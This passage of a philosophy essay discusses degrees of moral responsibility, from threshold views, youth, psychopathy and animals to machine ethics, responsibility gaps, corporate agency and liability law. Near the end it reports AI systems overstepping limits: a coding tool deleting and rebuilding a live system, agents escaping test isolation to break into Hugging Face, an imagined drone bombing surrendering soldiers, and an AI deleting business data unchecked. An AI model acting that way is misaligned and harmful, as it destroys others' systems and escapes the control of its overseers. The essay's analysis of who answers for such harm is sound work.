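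Those allowances matter most near the threshold, where a tiny difference in ability decides whether someone counts as a responsible agent. It would be unfair if people just above it deserved as much blame as people well above it. If they deserve only a little, the cutoff is much less troubling and the threshold view is more plausible. But then Fischer and Ravizza would say that a barely competent person is fully a responsible agent who deserves little blame, while Coates and Swenson would say that the same person is less responsible. It is hard to see what practical difference this makes, and both sides need an account of what makes someone deserve less blame.

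### Two broken promises

Coates and Swenson's main example involves two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has been suffering from serious but not disabling depression and couldn't get herself off the couch. Thomas knew he ought to come, but one of his favourite films was on television. You would probably resent both at first, then soften towards Marcia when you heard her explanation.

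Both friends meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for guidance control. Marcia knows that her promise was a reason to come and admits that she has been failing all her friends lately, so she recognises reasons in an understandable pattern. She would also have left her flat if it had been on fire, or if a reliable caller had offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour. The same is true of Thomas.

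Coates and Swenson explain why Thomas deserves more blame by asking how different things would have had to be for each friend to act on a sufficient reason. They use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Two worlds are close if their differences are few or minor. In some very close worlds, Thomas feels slightly less lazy or the film is dull, and he comes to the airport. Marcia would have stayed on the couch in all of those worlds, and the nearest world in which she gets up may be the one with the fire. Coates and Swenson say this is what it means for keeping the promise to be harder for her.

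Coates and Swenson's account improves on Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of the agoraphobic who misses his daughter's wedding but would run from a fire. He still counts as responsible, but only barely. The account also handles the case of the neurosurgeon's hidden device, which makes it much harder for the malicious man to do anything but push. Coates and Swenson ignore the device because it played no part in causing the push.

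The ability to recognise reasons can also vary. Coates and Swenson compare Alexandra, who is fourteen, with Davis, who is thirty-seven. Each robs a convenience store, and each would have walked away on noticing a security camera. The possible world in which they notice one is equally close for both, so its closeness can't explain why Alexandra seems less responsible. Coates and Swenson say she is sensitive to fewer moral reasons than Davis, and applies them less consistently, because she has less experience. They add that teenagers tend to have trouble controlling their impulses.

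Distance between worlds is less convincing as a measure when the obstacle is the person's own ill will. Suppose one man pushes his neighbour on a whim and would have stopped if she had smiled at him. Another hates her so much that only an armed guard would have stopped him. The second man acts well only in a far more distant world, so by this measure he deserves less blame, but most people would think he deserves at least as much. Coates and Swenson consider a similar problem about racists who no longer see reasons to treat people equally. If a racist made himself this way through years of hateful thoughts, they hold him responsible for that too. If his upbringing made him this way, they accept that he is somewhat less to blame. The same answer would apply to the second man only if he had cultivated his hatred.

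Nelkin's *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016) examines how hard it is to act well, which can mean how much effort it takes or how large a sacrifice it requires. Getting off the couch would have taken more effort for Marcia than for Thomas, though neither would have had to give up much. If Marcia had been well but would have lost her job by leaving work, the effort would have been small and the sacrifice large. In either case, she would have had a poorer opportunity to keep her promise than Thomas had. Difficulty lessens blame but increases praise, so if both friends had turned up, Marcia would have deserved more credit.

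The man who hates his neighbour is a problem here too, because leaving her alone would take him great effort. Hartford (2022) answers that difficulty lessens blame only so far as it casts doubt on the charge that someone didn't care enough. Marcia's depression explains why she stayed at home without showing that she cares little about her friends. The man's difficulty *is* his lack of concern, so it doesn't excuse him. This gives the right result for both, but concern alone can't explain every case. Alexandra may care too little about the shopkeeper because she is only beginning to appreciate what a robbery does to its victim. To explain why that should count in her favour, we still need to refer to her capacities.

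Our emotions may also be too crude to match all these degrees. If being responsible just means being a fitting target of attitudes like resentment, small differences in responsibility would require equally small differences in what it is fitting to feel. Shawn Wang calls this the granularity challenge. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, answers that human emotions are fine-grained enough, and gives the example of children, who gradually become partly responsible agents. Parents do seem to get angry with a four-year-old in a different way than with a fourteen-year-old, but their anger probably doesn't change noticeably from one birthday to the next.

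### How courts treat age and mental disorder

Courts must decide cases before philosophers can measure the distance between possible worlds, so legislators choose an age below which nobody can be guilty of a crime. That age is ten in England and Wales, twelve in Scotland, fourteen in Germany and Japan, and sixteen in Portugal. In 2019 the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child encouraged countries to set it at fourteen or higher. The Northern Territory of Australia raised its age from ten to twelve in 2023 and lowered it to ten again in 2024, after a change of government. The maturity of ten-year-olds there presumably did not change in that time, which fits Dennett's view that society draws the line.

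England used to combine a fixed age with a test of the individual child. For children from ten to thirteen, the prosecution had to prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not merely naughty. Two boys were ten when they murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, and the jury had to be satisfied that they knew this before convicting them. Parliament abolished the test in 1998, but much of Australia still uses a version of it. A fixed age is easier to apply, but it doesn't protect an eleven-year-old who is slow to develop.

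Above the minimum age, youth can still reduce a sentence. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people for crimes they committed before they were eighteen. It reasoned that young people are more impulsive, give in more easily to pressure from others, and have characters that are still forming. Christopher Simmons was seventeen when he planned a burglary and murder, and he assured his friends that they could get away with it because they were minors. He could evidently treat the law as a reason, which suggests that his capacities were above any plausible minimum. The Court didn't exempt him from responsibility, and he went on to serve a life sentence.

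Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2009) tested 935 people aged from ten to thirty. By about sixteen, participants did as well as adults on tests of reasoning and memory, but scores for impulse control, planning and resistance to pressure from friends kept improving into the twenties. If this is right, older teenagers differ from adults more in acting on reasons than in seeing them. However, much of the evidence on self-control came from participants' own descriptions of themselves. The results are also averages, so they can support a general rule about teenagers better than a judgement about any one of them.

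The insanity defence exempts some adults. English judges set out the traditional test in 1843, after Daniel M'Naghten killed the prime minister's secretary. The accused must have had a "disease of the mind" that kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. The broader *Model Penal Code* test covers anyone who, because of mental disease or defect, lacks "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that the conduct is wrong or to conform to the law. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the English test covers only recognising reasons, while the Code also covers reacting to them. Congress removed the ability to conform from the federal test in 1984, two years after a jury acquitted the man who had shot President Reagan. One objection to including it was that experts can't reliably distinguish an impulse that someone could not resist from one that he merely did not resist.

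A verdict of insanity is all-or-nothing, but diminished responsibility is a matter of degree. In England, it reduces murder to manslaughter if a recognised medical condition substantially impaired the killer's ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or control himself. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, but judges can choose the sentence for manslaughter. Under the sentencing guideline, they decide how much responsibility the offender retained. The starting point is twenty-four years in prison if it was high, fifteen if medium and seven if low.

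English law therefore treats the killer as a responsible agent but lets his impaired capacity reduce the penalty. This is the combination that made the threshold view more plausible. It doesn't prove the view is correct, because courts have other reasons to use thresholds. People need to know in advance what the law requires, and a jury has to reach a verdict.

### Psychopaths and moral rules

Most defendants who plead insanity are confused about the facts, about right and wrong, or both. Psychopaths usually know what they are doing and can say that it is against the rules, but they may not see why the rules matter. Psychologists measure psychopathy with a checklist that scores traits such as callousness, lying and impulsiveness, up to a total of forty points. American researchers usually call someone a psychopath at thirty points or more, so the diagnosis places a threshold on a scale.

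James Blair (1995) adapted a test psychologists had developed for children. From about age four, most children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals about four moral transgressions, such as pulling someone's hair, and four breaches of convention, such as walking out of a classroom. The other patients distinguished the two kinds, but the psychopaths largely did not.

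The psychopaths treated breaches of convention as if they were moral wrongs, saying that even a teacher's permission would not make them acceptable. Blair, who had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of convention, suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules. They also referred less often to the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. The philosopher Neil Levy used findings like these to argue that psychopaths don't grasp the nature of moral wrongs and so aren't responsible for them.

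Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tested a larger group of 109 prisoners with a wide range of scores on the checklist. They told the prisoners how many of the acts other people considered wrong regardless of the rules, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners with higher total scores did no worse than the others at picking out these acts, though some individual traits and lower intelligence did predict worse results. In a meta-analysis, Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) found only a small relation between psychopathy and moral judgement.

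Blair's result is therefore weak evidence that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventions. But Aharoni's test can't show that they appreciate moral reasons, since someone could sort the acts correctly just by knowing what other people think, as an atheist may know which foods a religion forbids. No test of judgement alone can show whether a psychopath who knows what others consider wrong could treat this as a reason to stop. For now, it seems better to make some allowance for the individual psychopath's impairments than to exempt everyone who scores thirty or more.

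### Animals that help one another

Some animals seem to have one part of moral agency without the rest. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a plastic tube, which only the free rat could open. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube and release their cagemate. In the control groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat, only 5 of 40 learned to open it. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats opened both and often left some chocolate for their companions.

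The rats may have wanted company more than they wanted to help. In the original experiment, rats kept opening the tube even when the other rat came out into a separate space. But Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) changed the order of the conditions and found that rats were quick to open the door mainly when it let them be together. Bartal and colleagues (2016) gave rats an anti-anxiety drug and found that they still opened a tube of chocolate but mostly stopped releasing other rats. This suggests that the trapped rat's distress matters to the free one, but the free rat may only want to end its own discomfort.

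The evidence on fairness has weakened further. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) trained five capuchin monkeys to exchange a token for a slice of cucumber. The monkeys often refused the exchange or the cucumber if they saw another monkey get a grape, which they like better. De Waal and others took this as an early form of the sense of fairness. But a monkey may refuse cucumber because it has seen a grape and hoped for one. Oded Ritov and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 23 studies of 18 species and found no good evidence that animals reject unequal rewards because they are unequal.

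The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that an animal that helps others out of concern for them is a moral *subject*, a being that sometimes acts on moral motives. It isn't a moral agent, because it isn't responsible for what it does. On this view, a dog that comforts a crying child because the child is unhappy acts for a moral reason, even though it can't consider whether that reason is a good one. If Rowlands is right, a being can act for moral reasons without being open to blame, although the usual definition of a moral agent combines the two.

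Christine Korsgaard had already defended a stricter view in her reply to de Waal in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006). She allows that animals have purposes and can be affectionate, but she thinks morality begins with what she calls normative self-government, the ability to ask whether a motive is a good reason to act and then to act or hold back according to the answer. A kind dog has a motive we approve of, but it has not judged that motive to be right. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that we still have duties to animals as moral patients.

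Rowlands objects that reflection can't give us the control that Korsgaard needs. If a motive can control a dog, then a thought *about* a motive can control a person in the same way, so adding a higher level only repeats the problem there. This is a good objection if self-government has to mean ultimate control over one's motives, and it resembles Galen Strawson's regress. But reflection can still let a person change what he does when he is given a reason. If we tell a man that the person he is comforting has just attacked someone who needs help more urgently, he can act differently, whereas we can't reach the dog in this way. That is a good reason to hold only the man responsible, but it doesn't show that the dog's concern for the child had nothing to do with morality. Huck Finn's concern for Jim was a moral motive even though he hadn't judged it to be right, and he could have reflected better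 than he did.

### Grading machines

Writers on machine ethics have also proposed grades. The American philosopher James Moor (2006), in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

1. An *ethical-impact agent* has effects that matter morally. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced young boys, some of them enslaved, in camel races in Qatar.
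2. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or honesty built into its design. A cash machine gives out the right amount of money, but it has no representation of honesty.
3. An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and works out what to do from them.
4. A *full ethical agent* can also justify its judgements, as a normal adult can. Moor associated this kind with consciousness, intentionality and free will.

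In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on two scales, autonomy (how much a machine does without human direction) and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A machine low on both has at most *operational morality*, because its designers and users have already made the moral decisions. A machine further up has *functional morality*, meaning it can assess some of the moral features of a situation and respond to them. Full moral agency requires a high position on both scales.

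The table applies both schemes to the same examples. MedEthEx was an experimental program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. It advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, by weighing the patient's autonomy against the likely harm and benefit.

| Example | Moor's kind | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
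| Robot camel jockey | Ethical-impact | Low | None |
| Aircraft autopilot | Implicit | High | Low, limited to what its designers built in for safety and comfort |
| MedEthEx | Explicit | Low, since it only gives advice | Moderate, but only for one kind of decision |
| Normal adult | Full | High | High |

Moor's list makes MedEthEx look more advanced than an autopilot, which it is in one respect. But a person can reject MedEthEx's advice, while an autopilot may be flying several hundred people. Wallach and Allen's scales show this difference and make it easier to see why a machine that gains autonomy without gaining sensitivity is dangerous. Their scheme is therefore more useful to an engineer deciding what to let a machine do by itself.

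Neither scheme measures how much blame a machine deserves. An autopilot that could land in any weather would be more autonomous, but no better at understanding a passenger's complaint. Even sensitivity isn't enough, since MedEthEx could register that a treatment would harm a patient but couldn't question the weights it gave to harm and benefit. Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents comes closest to a threshold for responsibility. He acknowledged that many people see a bright line there that no machine could cross, but he thought nobody had shown that machines never would.

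## Who answers for a machine's harm when no human chose it

A machine may need very little human direction and still be unable to understand a complaint. If such a machine hurts someone in a way nobody planned, we can't blame the machine, and its makers may say it would be unfair to blame them. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
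2. The makers, owners and operators of a machine that learns may be unable to control or foresee what it does.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be to blame either.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

### How makers lose control

Matthias says the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by explaining in the manual what to expect. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

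Learning machines upset this arrangement. A programmer can read an older program line by line and correct its mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read this way, so people have to test it to find out what it will do. If it keeps learning after it is sold, those tests go out of date. Many such machines also learn by trial and error, so they can't learn without making mistakes. Human supervision may not help, since nobody could check every decision of a system that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

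In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs his firm a lot of money. In another, a robot pet learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and it runs into a child. A third machine diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no pathologist. Its makers designed it to be very unlikely to miss a cancer, but it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people.

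The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Matthias asks whether the makers could have predicted the *particular* thing the machine did, which we don't usually require for blame. The firm that sold an angle grinder without a guard could not have said which disc would shatter, but it knew some would. The makers of a robot that can change how it runs could foresee that it might hit a child, and they could have limited its speed. Knowing how often a machine goes wrong can also help us decide who is responsible. Matthias denies this because such knowledge is no guarantee against errors, but we blame drunk drivers for the risk they take, even though most of them get home safely.

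The cancer program's makers, by contrast, knew about the false alarms and accepted them because missed cancers would be worse. If they were right and told the users, they did nothing wrong, and the patient who gets a false alarm has been unlucky.

### Sparrow on punishing a weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that correctly identifies enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and bombs them anyway. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the aircraft does it.

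The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Sparrow also thinks that blaming them for an autonomous system's choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. A commanding officer is responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but this weapon chose its own target, so blaming the officer would mean holding him responsible for a decision he did not control.

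Sparrow also considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment must make the guilty suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, it would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

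Sparrow's condition about suffering seems too strong, since people are to blame for many small wrongs that nobody would think of punishing. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley argues that it could be reasonable to punish future robots if engineers can build them to respond to moral criticism. But Sparrow doesn't need the condition to rule out blaming a weapon that can't understand moral reasons.

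His treatment of the officer is more doubtful. He claims that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false of people. If a nightclub owner hires a bouncer he knows to be violent, and the bouncer beats up a customer, both men are to blame.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander doesn't fully control him but too young to be fully responsible. We don't think better of a commander because his soldiers were children. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. Sparrow could fairly reply that this conviction was for using the children, not for the killings they carried out. Even so, the gap in responsibility is much smaller than it would be if nobody had done anything wrong.

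### The wish for someone to punish

An insurer can compensate the family of someone killed by a robot, but the family may also want someone punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, cites psychological research suggesting that people who have been harmed look for a guilty person who deserves punishment. He expects that as robots cause more of the harm, more people will look for such a person and not find one. He calls this the retribution gap, and he thinks it is harder to close than a gap in compensation because anyone can pay compensation, while retribution is meant only for the guilty. He worries that people will pick scapegoats or stop trusting the courts, though he also sees an opportunity for those who want to abandon retribution.

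Danaher's argument is about what people want, which doesn't establish that they ought to get it. Kraaijeveld argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) that the intuitions behind retribution are unreliable. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), Gogoshin assumes that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI, but denies that AI creates them or that they are unique to it. She thinks our practices of blame were already badly flawed, and that AI makes them neither very different nor much worse. She also cites Peter Königs, who thinks that sanctions aimed at preventing future harm could satisfy the public. Caruso and Pereboom would presumably agree with much of this, since they deny that even human wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Scapegoating would still be a danger, whether or not the wish for retribution is justified.

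In a later article, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Suppose two patients need a hospital's last ventilator. Whichever patient the doctor chooses, she may feel for the rest of her life that she wronged the other. Letting a machine choose could spare her this. But somebody still has to decide what the machine should count in a patient's favour, and if the hospital stops discussing that decision, it only hides the choice.

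### Whether there is a gap at all

The four-step argument shows at most that nobody is to blame, which is also true of a storm. A responsibility gap also requires that blame seem called for. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define such a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They think there are no such cases, because either the harm was an accident and blame isn't fitting, or a person is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is for a crash.

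Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer took a similar view in 2017, arguing that our everyday ideas about responsibility can cover the new cases. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap, but argues instead that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that can include machines, since we can ask for an explanation of what a machine did, correct it or stop using it. These are sensible responses to an accident, but correcting a machine is a kind of repair, so Tigard's reply works only if "responsibility" covers more than blame.

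Johannes Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap without requiring that blame be fitting. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the definition roughly as follows: a gap exists when something that can act, but can't be responsible, does a thing for which nobody else is fully responsible, and for which a normal human being would have been responsible had they done it. Such cases surely exist, as when a careful neighbour's dog slips a sound collar and knocks a woman down the steps. Himmelreich accepts that animals can produce gaps and that not every gap is equally worrying. We don't treat the gaps that dogs produce as a threat to the foundations of morality, so a gap of this kind need not be a crisis when a machine produces it.

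*Responsibility gaps and technology* connects this dispute to an older one about how much the reactive attitudes matter. A victim who finds nobody to resent has lost something if responsibility is mainly about who can fairly be resented. But if it is mainly about who must explain the harm and put it right, we can nearly always find somebody responsible.

### Answering for the decision to use it

Most of the people in these examples chose to put a machine where it could do harm. As Johnson argued about the worm that learns, people who release something they can't control may be to blame for releasing it.

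This reply is strongest when the user had a safer option or ignored a known danger, and weaker when the machine was the best choice available and everyone took reasonable care. Matthias thinks we can't do without learning machines. If that is true of a particular machine, using it may be justified even though it will sometimes hurt people. So we can use this reply to decide where to look for a guilty person, but we won't find one in every case.

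People also risk blaming whoever was nearest. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They describe a thirteen-hour outage in December 2025, caused when Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system it was supposed to repair. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that nobody could have stepped in before the tool finished.

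People could have acted earlier, though. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had not extended that rule to the tool. If so, the outage traces back to the company's procedures as well as to the engineer.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we should worry instead about *control gaps*, in which an agent can cause more than it can morally control. They argue that people have a duty to close these gaps, for instance by keeping meaningful human control or by engineering a machine so that its mistakes do little harm. This is good advice for preventing accidents, and it also helps us assign blame afterwards, because someone who neglected the duty did something wrong even if they could not have predicted the particular accident.

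### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The careful dog owner would probably apologise to the woman, drive her to hospital and offer to pay for what she needs. We would think less of him if he said it was the dog's doing and walked off. He can do all this without believing he did anything wrong. He keeps the dog for his own pleasure, so it seems fair that he, rather than a passer-by, should pay when it hurts someone. This is sometimes a legal requirement. In California, for example, a dog's owner is generally liable for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before.

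Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, in return for the prestige of a high office. That responsibility would give them a strong reason to refuse weapons they didn't trust.

But people can't volunteer for guilt as they can for debts and duties. A man who offers to serve a murderer's sentence doesn't become a murderer. An officer who had taken every precaution might owe the victims an explanation and compensation because he had promised them, but it would still be wrong to consider him a war criminal. The proposal could therefore settle who must explain the harm and compensate the victims, but it would not close Danaher's gap.

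Gogoshin discusses a related idea from Elinor Mason, who thinks people can become responsible for acts that result from biases they can't fully control by choosing to take responsibility for those acts. Mason limits this to a person's own acts. What a robot does isn't its owner's act, so the owner is more like a dog owner answering for a dog than a person answering for their own biased behaviour.

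### When a company is the agent

A company often answers for a machine's harm, though a company isn't human either. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent, with aims and judgements that are not just those of its members. In an invented example of how this could happen, three directors must decide whether to build a factory. Their company's policy is to build only if the factory would be safe for the workers, safe for the river and legal.

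| | Safe for the workers? | Safe for the river? | Legal? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and then applies the policy, the company will build the factory, even though every director thinks it shouldn't. List and Pettit's formal results show more generally that a group can't always be consistent if its view on each question depends only on what its members think about that question.

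If the factory then poisons the river, the decision was the company's, even though no director agreed with it. The directors can still be blamed, because they could have noticed the odd result and voted again. List accepts that people can answer for what a group does if they carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. But he thinks their shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm seems to deserve. His view depends on responsibility having to add up to a certain total, which is doubtful, since two people can each be fully to blame for one injury.

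List's case is more convincing when the fault lies in how an organisation works. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody as responsible as the disaster seemed to warrant. Britain later created an offence of corporate manslaughter, based on how an organisation manages its activities.

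List says that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and has control over what it chooses. He thinks well-run companies meet these conditions through, for example, ethics committees and compliance departments. He describes group agents as a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. He concludes that a future machine could be responsible too, though he says existing ones do not meet the conditions. He would allow autonomous machines to make high-stakes decisions only if they were fit to be held responsible or someone else had taken on full responsibility for them.

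### Why a company can answer where its product cannot

If the automatic door knocks the woman down, she can write to the firm that installed it. Unlike the door, somebody there can understand her letter, find out why the sensor failed, apologise on the firm's behalf and change how often it inspects its doors. The firm can also pay her from its own money.

The firm can do all this because it has people in it. List considers this objection and replies that it matters whether the organisation can respond to reasons, not how it does so. This seems right about companies. But the example shows only what a group of people who understand reasons can do, not whether a machine could do the same without any people inside it.

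Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that designers fix the beliefs and desires a machine acts on, which is much like secretly manipulating a person. A company has designers too, but in his view its members bring their own free choices to it. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its design left it enough freedom. His argument has the same problem as Johnson's about learning programs, since parents and teachers shape people too. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that institutions can deliberate about their reasons and act on the result, while present AI systems can't and are tools of the people and states that use them. This is a better reason for treating institutions and AI systems differently, because it depends on what they can do rather than where they came from.

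Sparrow's condition that a responsible agent must be able to suffer is hard to apply to companies. A fined company doesn't feel anything, though its shareholders and staff may suffer, including some who did nothing wrong. Under Sparrow's condition, either companies are never responsible or their members must suffer on their behalf. List avoids this problem by not requiring the ability to suffer.

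In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The EU has not adopted the idea. Such a robot could pay only with money somebody had given it, so makers might use its legal status to limit what they owed.

### Where the law puts the burden

In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. According to the preamble,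 a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

The directive will still leave some victims to bear their losses themselves. It would probably help the child whom Matthias's robot injured, but not the executive in the lift, because it covers injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial loss. The healthy patient might claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but would lose if the program was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence.

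The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault had led to what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so that October. Claims based on fault still fall mostly under national law. Medsker and Virmani see the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulation, but leave out the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier to claim for injuries.

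California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, point to someone else's fault, or use Matthias's point about foresight to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse without relying on a special law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline liable for what appeared on its website and awarded the passenger C$812.

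In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack. By tracing the attack to its own agents, OpenAI accepted causal responsibility for it, but did not thereby admit moral or legal fault. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI. He was asking the company, rather than the agents, to answer for the attack.

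METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents had been taking part in a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated. Even if nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, people chose to run the test and decided how to isolate them. Whether those people were at fault depends on what they knew about the risk and what precautions they could have taken. After July, OpenAI could hardly claim that another such break-in was unforeseeable.

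## How people in fact blame machines

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Senator Hawley put his questions to the company. But in surveys, many people put some of the blame on the machine itself, even when the story they are given mentions the people who made and used it.

If responsibility rests on the ability to respond to reasons, blaming machines could be a mistake, like the trial of the sow at Savigny. If it rests on our reactive attitudes, a settled habit of resenting machines could be evidence that some of them are responsible. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) accept that people may be wrong to blame machines, but argue that the habit would still gain moral and legal significance if it spread. That is a good reason to study the habit, but it doesn't show that the blame is correct.

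### The minds people see in machines

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked more than 2,000 people online to compare thirteen characters, two at a time, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. One question was which character was more able to feel pain. The answers fell mostly along two dimensions, *experience*, which included hunger, fear and pleasure, and *agency*, which included planning, memory and self-control. Respondents credited Kismet with some agency but hardly any experience. They thought characters with more agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and they were more reluctant to hurt characters with more experience.

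These dimensions roughly match the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a similar pattern for newer systems, with people attributing moderate moral agency to them but very little standing as patients. In a survey by Pauketat and Anthis, people placed robots and AI further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees and murderers. People therefore see AI as a little like the unfeeling moral agent that Semler thinks possible. But planning and memory count towards the agency score, so a high score doesn't show that people think a robot understands right and wrong.

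### Whether machines get more blame than people

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues told people about a runaway train in a coal mine that would kill the four miners on board unless someone switched it to a side track, where it would kill one miner. In some versions a repairman had to decide, and in others a repair robot did. Respondents blamed the robot more than the man for leaving the train on its course. They also more strongly expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner, so they seem to have held it to a different standard.

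Stuart and Kneer got the opposite result with a different story. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. When people in the area fell ill, the robot got less blame than the employee or the company, although respondents thought the act about equally wrong whoever did it.

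Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story about harm in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents' wish to punish averaged 1.4 for an AI program or robot and 2.4 for a human.

Reviews of the field disagree too. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* says people tend to blame AI more than human agents, while *The AI Double Standard* (2024) calls the evidence unclear and notes that discrimination by a human seems to cause more outrage. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Whichever one broke a norm got more blame, whether it was the human or the machine. The comparison depends so much on the story that there is probably no general answer to which gets more blame.

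People are also more divided than averages suggest. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. Of 190 mock jurors, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. One juror gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35 per cent, but added that it could only do what the company's settings allowed.

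### What moves blame

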